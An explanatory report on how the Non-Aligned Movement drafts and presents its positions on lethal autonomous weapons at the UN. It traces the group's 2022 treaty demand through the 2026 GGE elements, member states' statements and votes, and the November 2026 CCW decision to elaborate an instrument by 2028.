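# The Non-Aligned Movement on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence at the United Nations

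## What the Non-Aligned Movement is and how it speaks at the UN

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is a group of 121 states, most of them developing countries, that agree on common positions and present them jointly at the United Nations. Disarmament is among its oldest subjects. More recently, it has taken up autonomous weapons, on which it calls for a treaty, and artificial intelligence (AI), for which it wants all states to write the rules together inside the UN.

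Autonomous weapons, which the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Diplomats call these two steps the "critical functions". Official definitions differ, and governments still argue over whether the term should cover defensive systems already in service. The main law that applies to them is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and its rule of precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

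The Non-Aligned Movement argues its case on autonomous weapons mainly in two places. One is a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The CCW is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The other is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York, which handles disarmament and international security and includes every UN member.

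### A group without a charter

The Movement dates from the Cold War. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, traces the idea to a 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia. The Yugoslav president Josip Broz Tito did much to turn it into an organisation, and the first summit met in Belgrade in September 1961. Members were to stay out of multilateral alliances tied to the rivalry between the great powers. The Movement kept admitting members after the Cold War ended and Yugoslavia broke up. The latest is South Sudan, which became the 121st member in January 2024, according to *South Sudan joins Non-Aligned Movement* in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. India and Pakistan both belong, as do Iran and Saudi Arabia, and North Korea and Singapore, so members cannot be assumed to agree on any weapon.

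NAM has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The state that hosts a summit chairs the movement until the next one, and its foreign ministry and its mission in New York do the administrative work. Under the working methods that NAM leaders adopted in Havana (Non-Aligned Movement, 2006), the chair passes between regions every three years, though a term can run longer, as Azerbaijan's did from October 2019 to January 2024. Uganda holds the chair now. Its term runs until 2027, according to *Non-Aligned Movement Reaffirms Multilateralism, Inclusive Trading System*, a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

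### From a summit text to a speech

A group position begins with a long document that leaders adopt by consensus at the summit, the movement's highest body. The summit's host prepares the draft and should circulate it at least a month ahead. The current document is the Non-Aligned Movement's *Final Document* (2024), from the Kampala summit of 19–20 January 2024. Between summits, ministers review how members have carried out the leaders' decisions and deal with urgent matters, as ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) did in Kampala in October 2025. Leaders do not always attend summits in person. NTI counted thirty-five heads of state at the 2012 summit and ten at the 2016 summit.

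All members of the movement sit in the Coordinating Bureau in New York, which is supposed to meet monthly at ambassador level. Working groups prepare positions on particular subjects. When ministers wrote the movement's older rules in Cartagena, Colombia, they wanted similar arrangements in other UN cities (Non-Aligned Movement, 1996). Geneva has one, called the "Geneva Chapter".

An informal note from the chair's office, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Recommended Guidelines for Enhancing the Implementation of the Working Methods and Practice*, describes how a draft becomes a statement:

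1. The chair circulates the draft and names the delegation that wrote it.
2. Members have at least 48 business hours to comment or object.
3. If the text changes, they have at least another 24 business hours for the new version.
4. Once members agree, one state delivers the statement for all of them.

A delegation that does not respond by the deadline has in effect agreed. The note concedes that members are short of staff, so a delegation may be silent because it supports the text or because its desk officer is overworked. A text can also go ahead despite open disagreement. Under NAM's rules, consensus means "substantial agreement" and "does not require or imply unanimity", and the note appears to let the chair proceed on that basis as long as the chair informs the members.

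The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working paper* (2022) on autonomous weapons shows how a summit position reaches the UN. Its first paragraph bases the position on the final document that heads of state and government adopted in Baku, Azerbaijan, in October 2019. Delegations expanded that position into twenty paragraphs, including the request for a treaty, and Venezuela then submitted the text to the GGE on the group's behalf. The paper is dated 9 August 2022, almost three years after the summit.

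The wording has lasted even longer. When Uganda spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) at the CCW parties' annual meeting that November, it repeated long passages of the 2022 paper almost word for word, including an ungrammatical sentence. It cited a ministerial document from July 2023 for the group's position, although the movement's leaders had met since then, in Kampala ten months before the speech. The last page still carried the contact details of Azerbaijan's mission. Delegations evidently start from the previous text and change only what they must. This keeps the position steady, but a repeated paragraph is weak evidence that governments have reconsidered the issue.

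It is even weaker evidence of how any one of them will vote. Under the Cartagena rules, members should make every effort to keep their national positions in line with the Movement's, but the rules contain no penalty for a member that does not.

### Who delivers the statements

Venezuela used to speak for the group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and Uganda does so now. *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists Venezuela as delivering the NAM statements in December 2021. The 2022 paper also came from Venezuela, although Azerbaijan chaired the Movement in both years. The most likely explanation is that Azerbaijan has never joined the CCW, whereas Venezuela, which had hosted the previous summit, is a party. Azerbaijan did speak for NAM at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2019. Uganda is both the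 chair and a CCW party, so it can speak for the group itself.

Indonesia has regularly spoken for NAM on disarmament in New York. It already chaired NAM's working group on disarmament in 1996. Ten years later it sent the Havana summit's positions to the First Committee in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Letter dated 2 October 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (2006). Cuba, the summit's host, sent the disarmament chapter to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Although the Havana rules call for working group coordinators to rotate, Indonesia was still delivering NAM's First Committee statements in 2025.

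In 2025 Uganda, as chair, gave the opening speech on 8 October, published as the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025). Indonesia spoke for the group in the later debates on particular weapons. Members then align themselves with the group in their own speeches. In the automatic transcript of 23 October, the United Nations' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025), Thailand, Nepal, Iran and Cuba each begin by aligning themselves with NAM's statement on weapons of mass destruction, then make their own points. Iran's speech largely condemned Israel, while Thailand's focused on regional workshops and technical cooperation.

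### "NAM and Other States Parties to the CCW"

The group signs its Geneva papers as NAM "and Other States Parties" to the CCW. The name covers NAM members that have joined the treaty and parties from outside the Movement that work with NAM in this forum. NAM members that haven't joined the treaty don't take part in its decisions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs warns in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) that the regional and political groups in the CCW differ in membership from groups with similar names elsewhere. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 statement names the "other" states, so readers can't tell from the texts exactly how many governments support them. NAM narrows its name under other treaties too. In April 2026, Uganda spoke on nuclear weapons for the "Non-Aligned States Parties" to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

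The first half of the formula leaves out many states. UNODA's list of parties to the CCW, updated in March 2025, has 128 entries. Comparing it with NTI's list of NAM members shows that 66 of the 121 members are parties and 55 are not. Indonesia, Iran and Malaysia never joined the treaty. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed it in 1981 or 1982 but never ratified it.

| Region | NAM members outside the CCW |
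|---|---|
| Africa (28) | Angola, Botswana, Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Congo, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt (signed only), Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Ethiopia, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Kenya, Libya, Mauritania, Mozambique, Namibia, Nigeria (signed only), Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan (signed only), Tanzania, Zimbabwe |
| Asia and the Pacific (18) | Azerbaijan, Bhutan, Brunei, Fiji, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Myanmar, Nepal, North Korea, Oman, Papua New Guinea, Syria, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vanuatu, Viet Nam, Yemen |
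| Latin America and the Caribbean (9) | Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Suriname |

Indonesia, which speaks for the group on disarmament in New York, is not a party to the CCW, so it could not speak as one in the Geneva forum where the treaty talks are supposed to happen. States outside the CCW may attend the GGE as observers, and some do. Thailand, for example, added its name to the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil read out for 39 parties. But observers speak after the parties and have no part in the decision. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only states that had joined the Convention and accepted that protocol. So even if NAM achieved all its aims in Geneva, Egypt, Iran and Indonesia would have no obligations under the protocol until they chose to take them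 on.

### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, explained the Geneva arrangement in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York. States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework treaty and, so far, five protocols, and its parties include all the major military powers. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a mandate to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument", and left open what kind of instrument this would be. It could be a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or something weaker, such as a political declaration. The mandate therefore covered discussion and drafting but did not require the group to negotiate a treaty.

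Consensus in the CCW is stricter than consensus inside NAM. The chair asks whether the meeting may take a decision, and the decision stands unless a party objects. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, illustrates the leverage this gives a single state. Russia agreed to confirm the old rules of procedure, a routine step, only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would avoid "politicized" statements and accusations against parties. It added that the decision would be void if anyone ignored that condition. The chair took note, saw no objection and moved on.

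The 66 NAM members that are parties to the CCW make up just over half of its parties, but they can't use that majority to adopt decisions because the CCW works by consensus. NAM and the CCW also apply consensus differently. A NAM member with doubts can let a group statement pass and later block the same demand in the CCW, where one objection is enough. Groups do have a role in filling CCW offices. The parties had reserved the presidency of the 2026 review conference for NAM, but the group put forward no candidate.

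The First Committee decides by majority vote. NAM includes 120 of the UN's 193 member states (the State of Palestine also belongs to NAM but has no vote at the UN), so its members could pass a resolution on their own if they all voted together. The 55 that are not in the CCW would have the same vote as any other state. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations that no government has to obey, but they can start talks. One such resolution called for the informal consultations on autonomous weapons where In den Bosch gave his briefing. The Assembly used the same power to convene the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

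In den Bosch defended the slower route with this sort of outcome in mind. He thought it better to take extra time and keep everybody on board than to end up with "a relatively quick fix" that the militarily significant states barely support. This is a serious argument, because a ban would restrain few of these weapons if the states most likely to build them did not join. But "everybody" in Geneva means the parties to the CCW, and nearly half of the Non-Aligned Movement's members are not parties.

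## The treaty on autonomous weapons that the group asks for

The Non-Aligned Movement made its most detailed case for a treaty in the working paper that Venezuela submitted to the GGE in August 2022. In paragraph 17 the group asks for a legally binding instrument under the CCW, in practice a new protocol, with both "prohibitions and regulations". Diplomats call this the two-tier approach because the treaty would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict how armed forces use the rest. In paragraph 18 the group asks for a stronger GGE mandate that "must focus on a legally binding instrument". The mandate at the time was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures.

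Paragraph 19 deals with the alternatives being discussed at the time, including a political declaration, a code of conduct, national reviews of new weapons and a committee of experts. The group accepts that states might adopt such measures, but says they "cannot be a substitute" for a treaty. In September 2026, Switzerland told the United Nations preparatory meeting that it could accept a package of binding and voluntary rules. By the standard in paragraph 19, such a package would satisfy the group as long as it included a treaty.

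The group never specifies which weapons the treaty should ban and which it should only regulate. For the GGE's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under this proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not a house that becomes a target because soldiers have moved in. A negotiator could draft treaty clauses from the ICRC's proposal, but would have to infer from the NAM paper which weapons to ban, using the group's definition and its rule on human control, which are hard to reconcile.

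### Where the definition leads

The group defines LAWS in paragraph 8 as weapons that can select and engage a target on their own "without the direct control or supervision of a human". In paragraphs 9 and 12 it demands that all weapons stay under the "direct control and supervision of humans at all times". Any weapon that fits the definition breaks this rule, so every LAWS would be illegal and the treaty's regulations on LAWS would not apply to anything.

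One way to make sense of the position is to stress the word "can". A weapon would then count as a LAWS if it has a mode in which it picks and attacks targets alone, even if its crew never switches that mode on. The treaty could ban that mode and regulate the weapon. Another way is to apply the regulations to weapons outside the definition. The group does want to discuss "semi-autonomous weapons", and in paragraph 18 it asks for rules that ensure "meaningful human control over weapons systems" in general. The group doesn't choose between these readings, and the choice would affect weapons that already exist.

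An air-defence system in automatic mode tracks incoming missiles by radar, selects the threatening ones and fires at them, because they arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The crew watches and can stop it. Because of this supervision, the system isn't a LAWS under paragraph 8, at least while the crew uses it this way. But paragraph 9 requires direct control as well as supervision, and a crew that can only interrupt arguably lacks direct control. Taken literally, paragraph 9 would therefore outlaw a common defence against missiles, even though the system falls outside the group's definition of a LAWS. It's doubtful that the group meant this.

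A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. If an operator approves each target, a human is making the selection, so the munition falls outside paragraph 8 and seems to satisfy paragraph 9. But after the approval it may steer itself through the final dive, and jamming may cut the radio link, so the operator doesn't control it "at all times". The same is true of many homing missiles. And if a software setting lets the munition attack without approval, it counts as a LAWS on a reading that stresses the word "can".

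An operator who has two seconds to approve a computer's suggestion has only nominal control. The group partly acknowledged this in paragraph 10, where it called for a common understanding of what "meaningful" or "effective" human control "entails in practice" but didn't offer one.

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a different test. His description, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), covers any system able to find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". Under this definition, an air-defence system counts as a LAWS even when a crew supervises it, provided the crew doesn't intervene.

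In den Bosch explained the final version on 4 September 2026, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of its makers' purpose. A weapon still meets the definition if its users give it a category of targets and let it decide which ones to attack. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that personnel have themselves identified. The GGE could use such a broad definition because it didn't propose to ban everything the definition covers.

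### The argument for a treaty

The group's reasons lie scattered across the 2022 paper. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Machines cannot make the judgments that international humanitarian law requires.
2. The legal duties of people who plan and carry out attacks cannot pass to a machine.
3. States must answer for unlawful acts that these weapons cause.
4. An arms race in autonomous weapons would widen the technology gap between states.
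5. Existing law and voluntary measures do not solve these problems.
6. So states need a treaty.

The paper refers to the "inability of these weapons to exercise human judgment". That is true of every machine, including an artillery shell. The law requires the officer who fires the shell to weigh civilian harm against military gain, and a critic will ask why an autonomous weapon should be different. The best reply is that an officer can weigh the expected harm only by knowing roughly where, when and against what the weapon will strike, and someone who releases a weapon to search a city for a week doesn't know this. This reply supports limits on time, area and type of target, but not a requirement for direct control at all times, since a system that guards a ship for an hour in open sea could stay well within those limits without it.

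Russia goes further and sees the weapons as a humanitarian gain. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, its delegate spoke of "big advantages" that could significantly reduce harm. This argument has some merit, since a machine doesn't panic or take revenge and can hold its fire even when that risks its own destruction. However, the delegate gave no figures or examples, and a software fault could recur in every copy of the weapon.

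Even if Russia is right, it has answered only the legal objection. In paragraph 12 the group also calls it "unethical" to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Greater accuracy will not change the minds of people who believe this, so weapons trials cannot settle their disagreement with people who care only about the number of civilian deaths and want whichever weapon causes fewer.

The claim that legal duties stay with people is much less controversial. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025, already described international humanitarian law as imposing obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Opponents of a treaty can cite this in their favour, since the duty already exists and falls on humans. The group could answer that a duty achieves little if the person who bears it cannot foresee what the weapon will do. War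 crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly didn't expect the weapon to hit a school may have had neither. A treaty could specify what officers must find out before they use the weapon. The draft moved in this direction, but it said only that states "should" provide testing, training and understandable controls.

State responsibility raises a similar objection. A state already answers for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. The practical difficulty is proof, because an injured state would need to know whether a strike came from an order, a malfunction or an honest mistake, and much of the evidence would be in the attacker's software. In September 2026 Türkiye stated for the record that the GGE's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A treaty would help the injured state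 if it required records or outside investigations, but the NAM paper proposes neither. The December draft called for investigations, but by each state's own "internal mechanisms".

The 2022 paper mentions the arms race in one line. Venezuela explained the thinking behind it more clearly in a speech for the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) that November, which Uganda largely repeated two years later. Both accused leading arms producers of applying a double standard by trying to restrict the small arms that other states buy for self-defence while modernising their own arsenals. They argued that limiting the most sophisticated weapons must be the "highest priority".

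A critic could answer that autonomy may narrow the military gap between rich and poor states. Cheap drones let weaker forces destroy expensive tanks and ships, and a ban would take that option from poor states while rich ones kept their aircraft and missiles. If the leading producers stayed out of the treaty, it would mainly restrain the states that are already behind. The group might reply that the chips, data and engineers behind the best systems are concentrated in a few countries. But it offers no evidence on this point, which is the weakest part of its case.

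The group mostly takes for granted that existing law isn't enough, but Russia disagrees. Its delegate argued in September 2026 that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, and saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but left its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Russia therefore agrees with the group that humans must keep control, but not about who decides what control means.

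If each of the CCW's 128 parties decides for itself, one may accept a stop button while another insists on human approval of every target. Austria warned the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This is the best argument for a common standard, and the group comes close to making it in paragraph 10 of its paper. A voluntary code could also set a common standard, but a treaty would add an obligation that a state couldn't simply drop once it became inconvenient in a war.

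### How the wording changed

Between 2022 and 2025 the group kept its demand for a treaty but said less and less about control. In the November 2022 speech, only three months after the working paper, Venezuela repeated the treaty demand and the list of subjects for a new mandate, but left out the definition of LAWS and both sentences on direct control. "Meaningful human control" remained as one item in the list.

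In its November 2024 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement still saw an "urgent need" for a treaty, but it pressed less hard on procedure. In 2022 it had said that the GGE's new mandate "must" focus on a binding instrument and take the listed subjects into account. Now it said that the GGE "may" consider those subjects while focusing on such an instrument. The Movement had less reason to push because the CCW parties had given the GGE a new mandate in 2023, although the Movement still expected a stronger mandate later. It also welcomed the GGE's 2023 conclusion that "control" is needed to uphold international law.

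Uganda's opening speech for the Non-Aligned Movement at the First Committee in October 2025 distinguished the position of the whole Movement from that of its CCW members. In paragraph 65 the whole Movement asks that the questions raised by LAWS be "thoroughly deliberated and examined" and urges states to make progress on the GGE's rolling text. The speech says that only "NAM States Parties to the CCW" have agreed that a treaty is urgently needed, which leaves out the 55 members outside the CCW. The passage also omits "meaningful human control" and human rights law, both of which the group had mentioned in 2022 and 2024.

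It would be wrong to count all 121 members behind the demand for a treaty on LAWS. Elsewhere in the speech, Uganda demands, for the whole Movement, a binding instrument to protect states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack, so the Movement can evidently ask for a new treaty in its own name when its members want to. The split might still be only drafting habit, because Uganda also attributes views on the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties to the members that have joined them.

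The group contributed less in writing in 2026, when the GGE settled its text. For that year's two sessions, UNODA (2026) lists working papers from Egypt, Türkiye and the ICRC, among others, but none from NAM.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The elements that the GGE adopted by consensus create no obligations in themselves. A few days later, In den Bosch summarised them for the preparatory meeting. They define LAWS, affirm that international humanitarian law applies, and contain prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgment, list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime, and cover responsibility and accountability.

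Delegations disagreed about the order of the words. The December 2025 draft had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new phrase, "control and human judgment", "human" modifies only "judgment", so a reader could think that a machine may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, had asked states to link "human" to both words. Greece also preferred the old wording, but according to another United Nations transcript, it told the GGE that it could support the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

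Accounts of the agreed text do not suggest that this control must be direct. Italy described it as exercised "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said that references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. That interpretation does not bind other states, but it fits Italy's description. An officer who limits the area and duration of an attack and then lets the weapon operate without further intervention could plausibly claim indirect control, but would clearly fail the test in paragraph 9 of the NAM paper. However, the group had dropped "direct" from its statements long before the GGE reached agreement, and the GGE's wording on control is close to what the group was asking for by 2025.

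The prohibitions add little to existing law. In the December draft, they covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armed forces are already forbidden to use such weapons, so Russia could accept the prohibitions without giving up its view that existing law suffices. The measures that would have changed practice more, such as limits on the duration and area of an attack or on the number of targets a weapon engages, were only recommendations, worded as things that states "should" do.

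The final text was narrower than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Several of the cuts concern subjects the group had raised in 2022.

| Subject | The group's position in 2022 | The GGE's final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Direct control and supervision of all weapons at all times | Control and human judgment, which Italy describes as direct or indirect control |
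| Applicable law | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law | International humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | A new mandate should cover ethical and moral concerns | No reference to ethical considerations |
| Development | Humans accountable for developing, deploying and using the weapons | No reference to design and development |
| Predictability | A "fundamental" concern that needs a common understanding | No reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability |
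| Legal form | A treaty | Left open |

The loss of the predictability requirement has practical consequences. In its comments on the July draft, the ICRC treated this requirement and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate as ways to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In den Bosch's summary mentions a looser requirement, that people can understand the use and expected effects of a LAWS in different circumstances. France said other subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

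Another deletion bears directly on the group's case against voluntary measures. Under one paragraph of the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that day's session, records his reasons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He found no wording that avoided both problems, and suggested that the subject might return in future negotiations. A non-binding text can thus make an existing duty look optional, which is a good reason to want a treaty, though the group didn't give it in paragraph 19.

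## How far member states follow the group, and what Geneva decided in 2026

A group position does not bind governments, so its influence depends partly on what members ask for when they speak for themselves. NAM's members in the CCW had a good occasion to do so from 7 to 9 September 2026, when the parties met in Geneva to prepare the Seventh Review Conference. The GGE had just adopted its report and its mandate was about to end. The Review Conference would decide in November whether to open negotiations.

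Eleven NAM members spoke about autonomous weapons, either in the general debate on the opening day or in the debate on the next mandate a day later. None spoke for the group, while the European Union delivered a joint statement for its members.

### What members asked for in September 2026

South Africa hardened its position within a day. In the general debate, according to the United Nations transcript, it wanted discussions to continue "in a structured manner" until the parties agreed on a negotiating mandate, and it set no date. The next day it wanted the review conference to provide "a clear negotiating mandate". It also cautioned against moving the subject to a forum outside the CCW, because separate processes could deepen divisions. The concern is reasonable, but it reduced South Africa's leverage, since a state that rules out every other forum cannot threaten to take the subject elsewhere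 if a party blocks the mandate.

Sri Lanka went further than NAM's 2022 paper. It wanted an explicit, time-bound mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and it called for a ban on weapons that operate outside human control, target people directly, or do not comply with humanitarian law. It also said that consensus "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress", but it urged the parties to be flexible rather than proposing a vote.

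India wanted the GGE to have enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". In the mandate debate, it warned against stigmatising new technology and against rules that would hinder legitimate research. It thought governments could use the GGE to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It also reminded the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities"; India itself has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours. These positions are hard to reconcile with the group's statement of November 2024. Speaking for every NAM member in the Convention, including India, the group told the CCW parties that there was an "urgent need" for a treaty.

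Singapore accepted that many would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. It raised the option of a mandate for more detailed legal and technical work, and said it would keep an open mind.

| Request in September 2026 | NAM members |
|---|---|
| Negotiations on a binding treaty or a new protocol | Cuba, Palestine, Panama, Philippines, Sri Lanka |
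| Negotiations on an instrument, legal form not specified | Bangladesh, Colombia, South Africa |
| A mandate to draft more specific provisions, type left open | Peru |
| Further expert work, as a preference (India) or an option (Singapore) | India, Singapore |

Eight of the eleven wanted negotiations, which suggests that many members share the group's demand. But only five tied the negotiations to binding law, and delegations with firm views are more likely to speak.

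Members also disagreed about consensus. Bangladesh called the CCW's consensus-based approach "particularly valuable", while Panama complained that some parties had turned it into a veto. Cuba wanted to ban LAWS and regulate semi-autonomous weapons, which may explain the awkward definition in the 2022 paper. No other member took that position in these debates.

### Who signed the joint statements

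In September 2025, NAM members could support negotiations just by adding their names to a joint statement that called the GGE's rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Brazil, which is not a NAM member, read out the statement. Of the 42 states that supported it, 13 belong to NAM: Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Lesotho, Malawi, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Sierra Leone and Thailand, which joined the statement as an observer.

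In November the coordinators, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), resubmitted the text as a working paper listing 44 states. Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined and Malawi had dropped off, bringing the NAM total to 15. The paper includes the three newcomers among the parties to the CCW. This is probably wrong, because UNODA's list of March 2025 omits them and the CCW still had 128 parties in November 2026.

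Only 12 of NAM's 66 CCW parties signed in September 2025. Uganda, Venezuela and Indonesia, which have all spoken for NAM on disarmament, signed neither version. India also signed neither, while Pakistan signed both.

Cuba, the Philippines and Sri Lanka did not sign, but a year later they asked for more than was in the statement, so a missing name did not necessarily mean opposition. Support also grew quickly in 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a running count kept by the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. By 4 September the count had reached 76 states, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Brazil's updated statement that week had 47 supporters.

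Much of the growth came from the African Group, for which Algeria spoke at the GGE's last session. All 26 African parties to the CCW belong to NAM. Together with the nine other NAM parties that signed in September 2025, this means at least 35 of the 66 had backed negotiations on the text, either by name or through the African Group. This is a far better result for NAM than the 2025 list, but it rests largely on another group statement, which has the same weakness. Just after the African Group called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations", South Africa, one of its members, told the preparatory meeting that discussions should continue until the parties agreed on a mandate.

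The 76 states supported versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the GGE cut several passages in its final week. Most supporters who spoke afterwards, including Cuba and Colombia, still thought the weaker text was a good enough starting point.

### Votes in New York

Support looks much broader in the General Assembly, where states have voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. According to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, 156 states voted in favour in the First Committee in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and 163 did in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

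The UN has 73 members outside the Movement. Even if all of them voted in favour, these totals mean that at least 83 NAM members did so in 2025 and at least 90 in 2026. The real figures are probably higher, because at least one non-member, Russia, has opposed these resolutions. At most 30 of NAM's 120 voting members voted against, abstained or stayed away in October 2026.

Most of the few votes against have nevertheless come from NAM members. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and all but Russia are members. In December 2024 the votes against came from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, and India was no longer among them.

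A vote in favour commits a state to little. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". A government that wants a treaty next year can vote for this, and so can one that wants the experts to talk for another five years. The large majorities therefore show that few states want to drop the subject, but they are poor evidence of how many NAM members want binding law.

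### The presidency that NAM did not take up

NAM had a chance to lead the review conference as well as speak at it. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) describes the Convention's trouble filling its offices. NAM was supposed to provide the chair of the 2025 annual meeting, but in September its coordinator reported that the group could not identify a candidate. The coordinators of the Western and Eastern European groups reported the same. A month later NAM nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, Uganda's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one, with no general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

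At the same meeting the Eastern European group gave up its right to name the president of the 2026 review conference, which the parties passed to NAM. Kafeero then told the preparatory committee that NAM was "not in the position to present a candidate". The Western European and Others Group nominated the Swiss ambassador, Julien Thoeni, on 17 June 2026, and the parties endorsed him a week later without a meeting.

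Neither Kafeero nor the 2025 report gave a reason. Varella (2025) comes closest to explaining it in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, written for Reaching Critical Will before NAM had declined. She was not surprised that few delegations wanted the job, because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate at earlier meetings, for example by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers. This would put off any candidate, and it is consistent with three groups having no one to offer in 2025. It doesn't explain why NAM, with 66 parties to choose from, failed to offer a candidate when the Western group did.

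The damage to NAM's influence was limited because the ambassador of Peru, a NAM member, chaired the conference's Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons and the future mandate. But Peru had volunteered individually. NAM would have been more convincing in accusing the big arms producers of holding back the rules if it had also been willing to run the meeting.

### From the September report to the November decision

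The GGE adopted its report by consensus at the end of its session on 4 September. It recommended that the parties endorse the agreed elements at the conference and decide there, again by consensus, how the work should continue. In October, 163 states voted for the draft resolution on the subject in the First Committee. The conference opened on Monday 16 November and was due to close that Friday.

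Before the talks began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Of the seven, only Panama is in NAM. Halfway through the week, campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding law (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

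Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed binding rules.

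Under the decision, the parties will "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether it will be legally binding. The seven countries and most of the NAM speakers in September had wanted the word "negotiate" instead. The GGE's mandate already used "elaborate" in 2022, when NAM was asking for a stronger mandate.

Still, the new task goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Experts now have to work on the instrument itself. A committed chair could turn that work into something close to a negotiation, as In den Bosch did with a mandate many had thought weak, but a reluctant party could also spend two years insisting that nobody has agreed to negotiate.

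Set against NAM's requests, the result is mixed:

- In 2022 the group asked for a mandate centred on a treaty, which the decision does not require.
- In a speech that November, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) supported continuing the GGE's work "based on an agreed mandate". The parties did agree on one.
- The group wanted the work to stay in the CCW, and it will.

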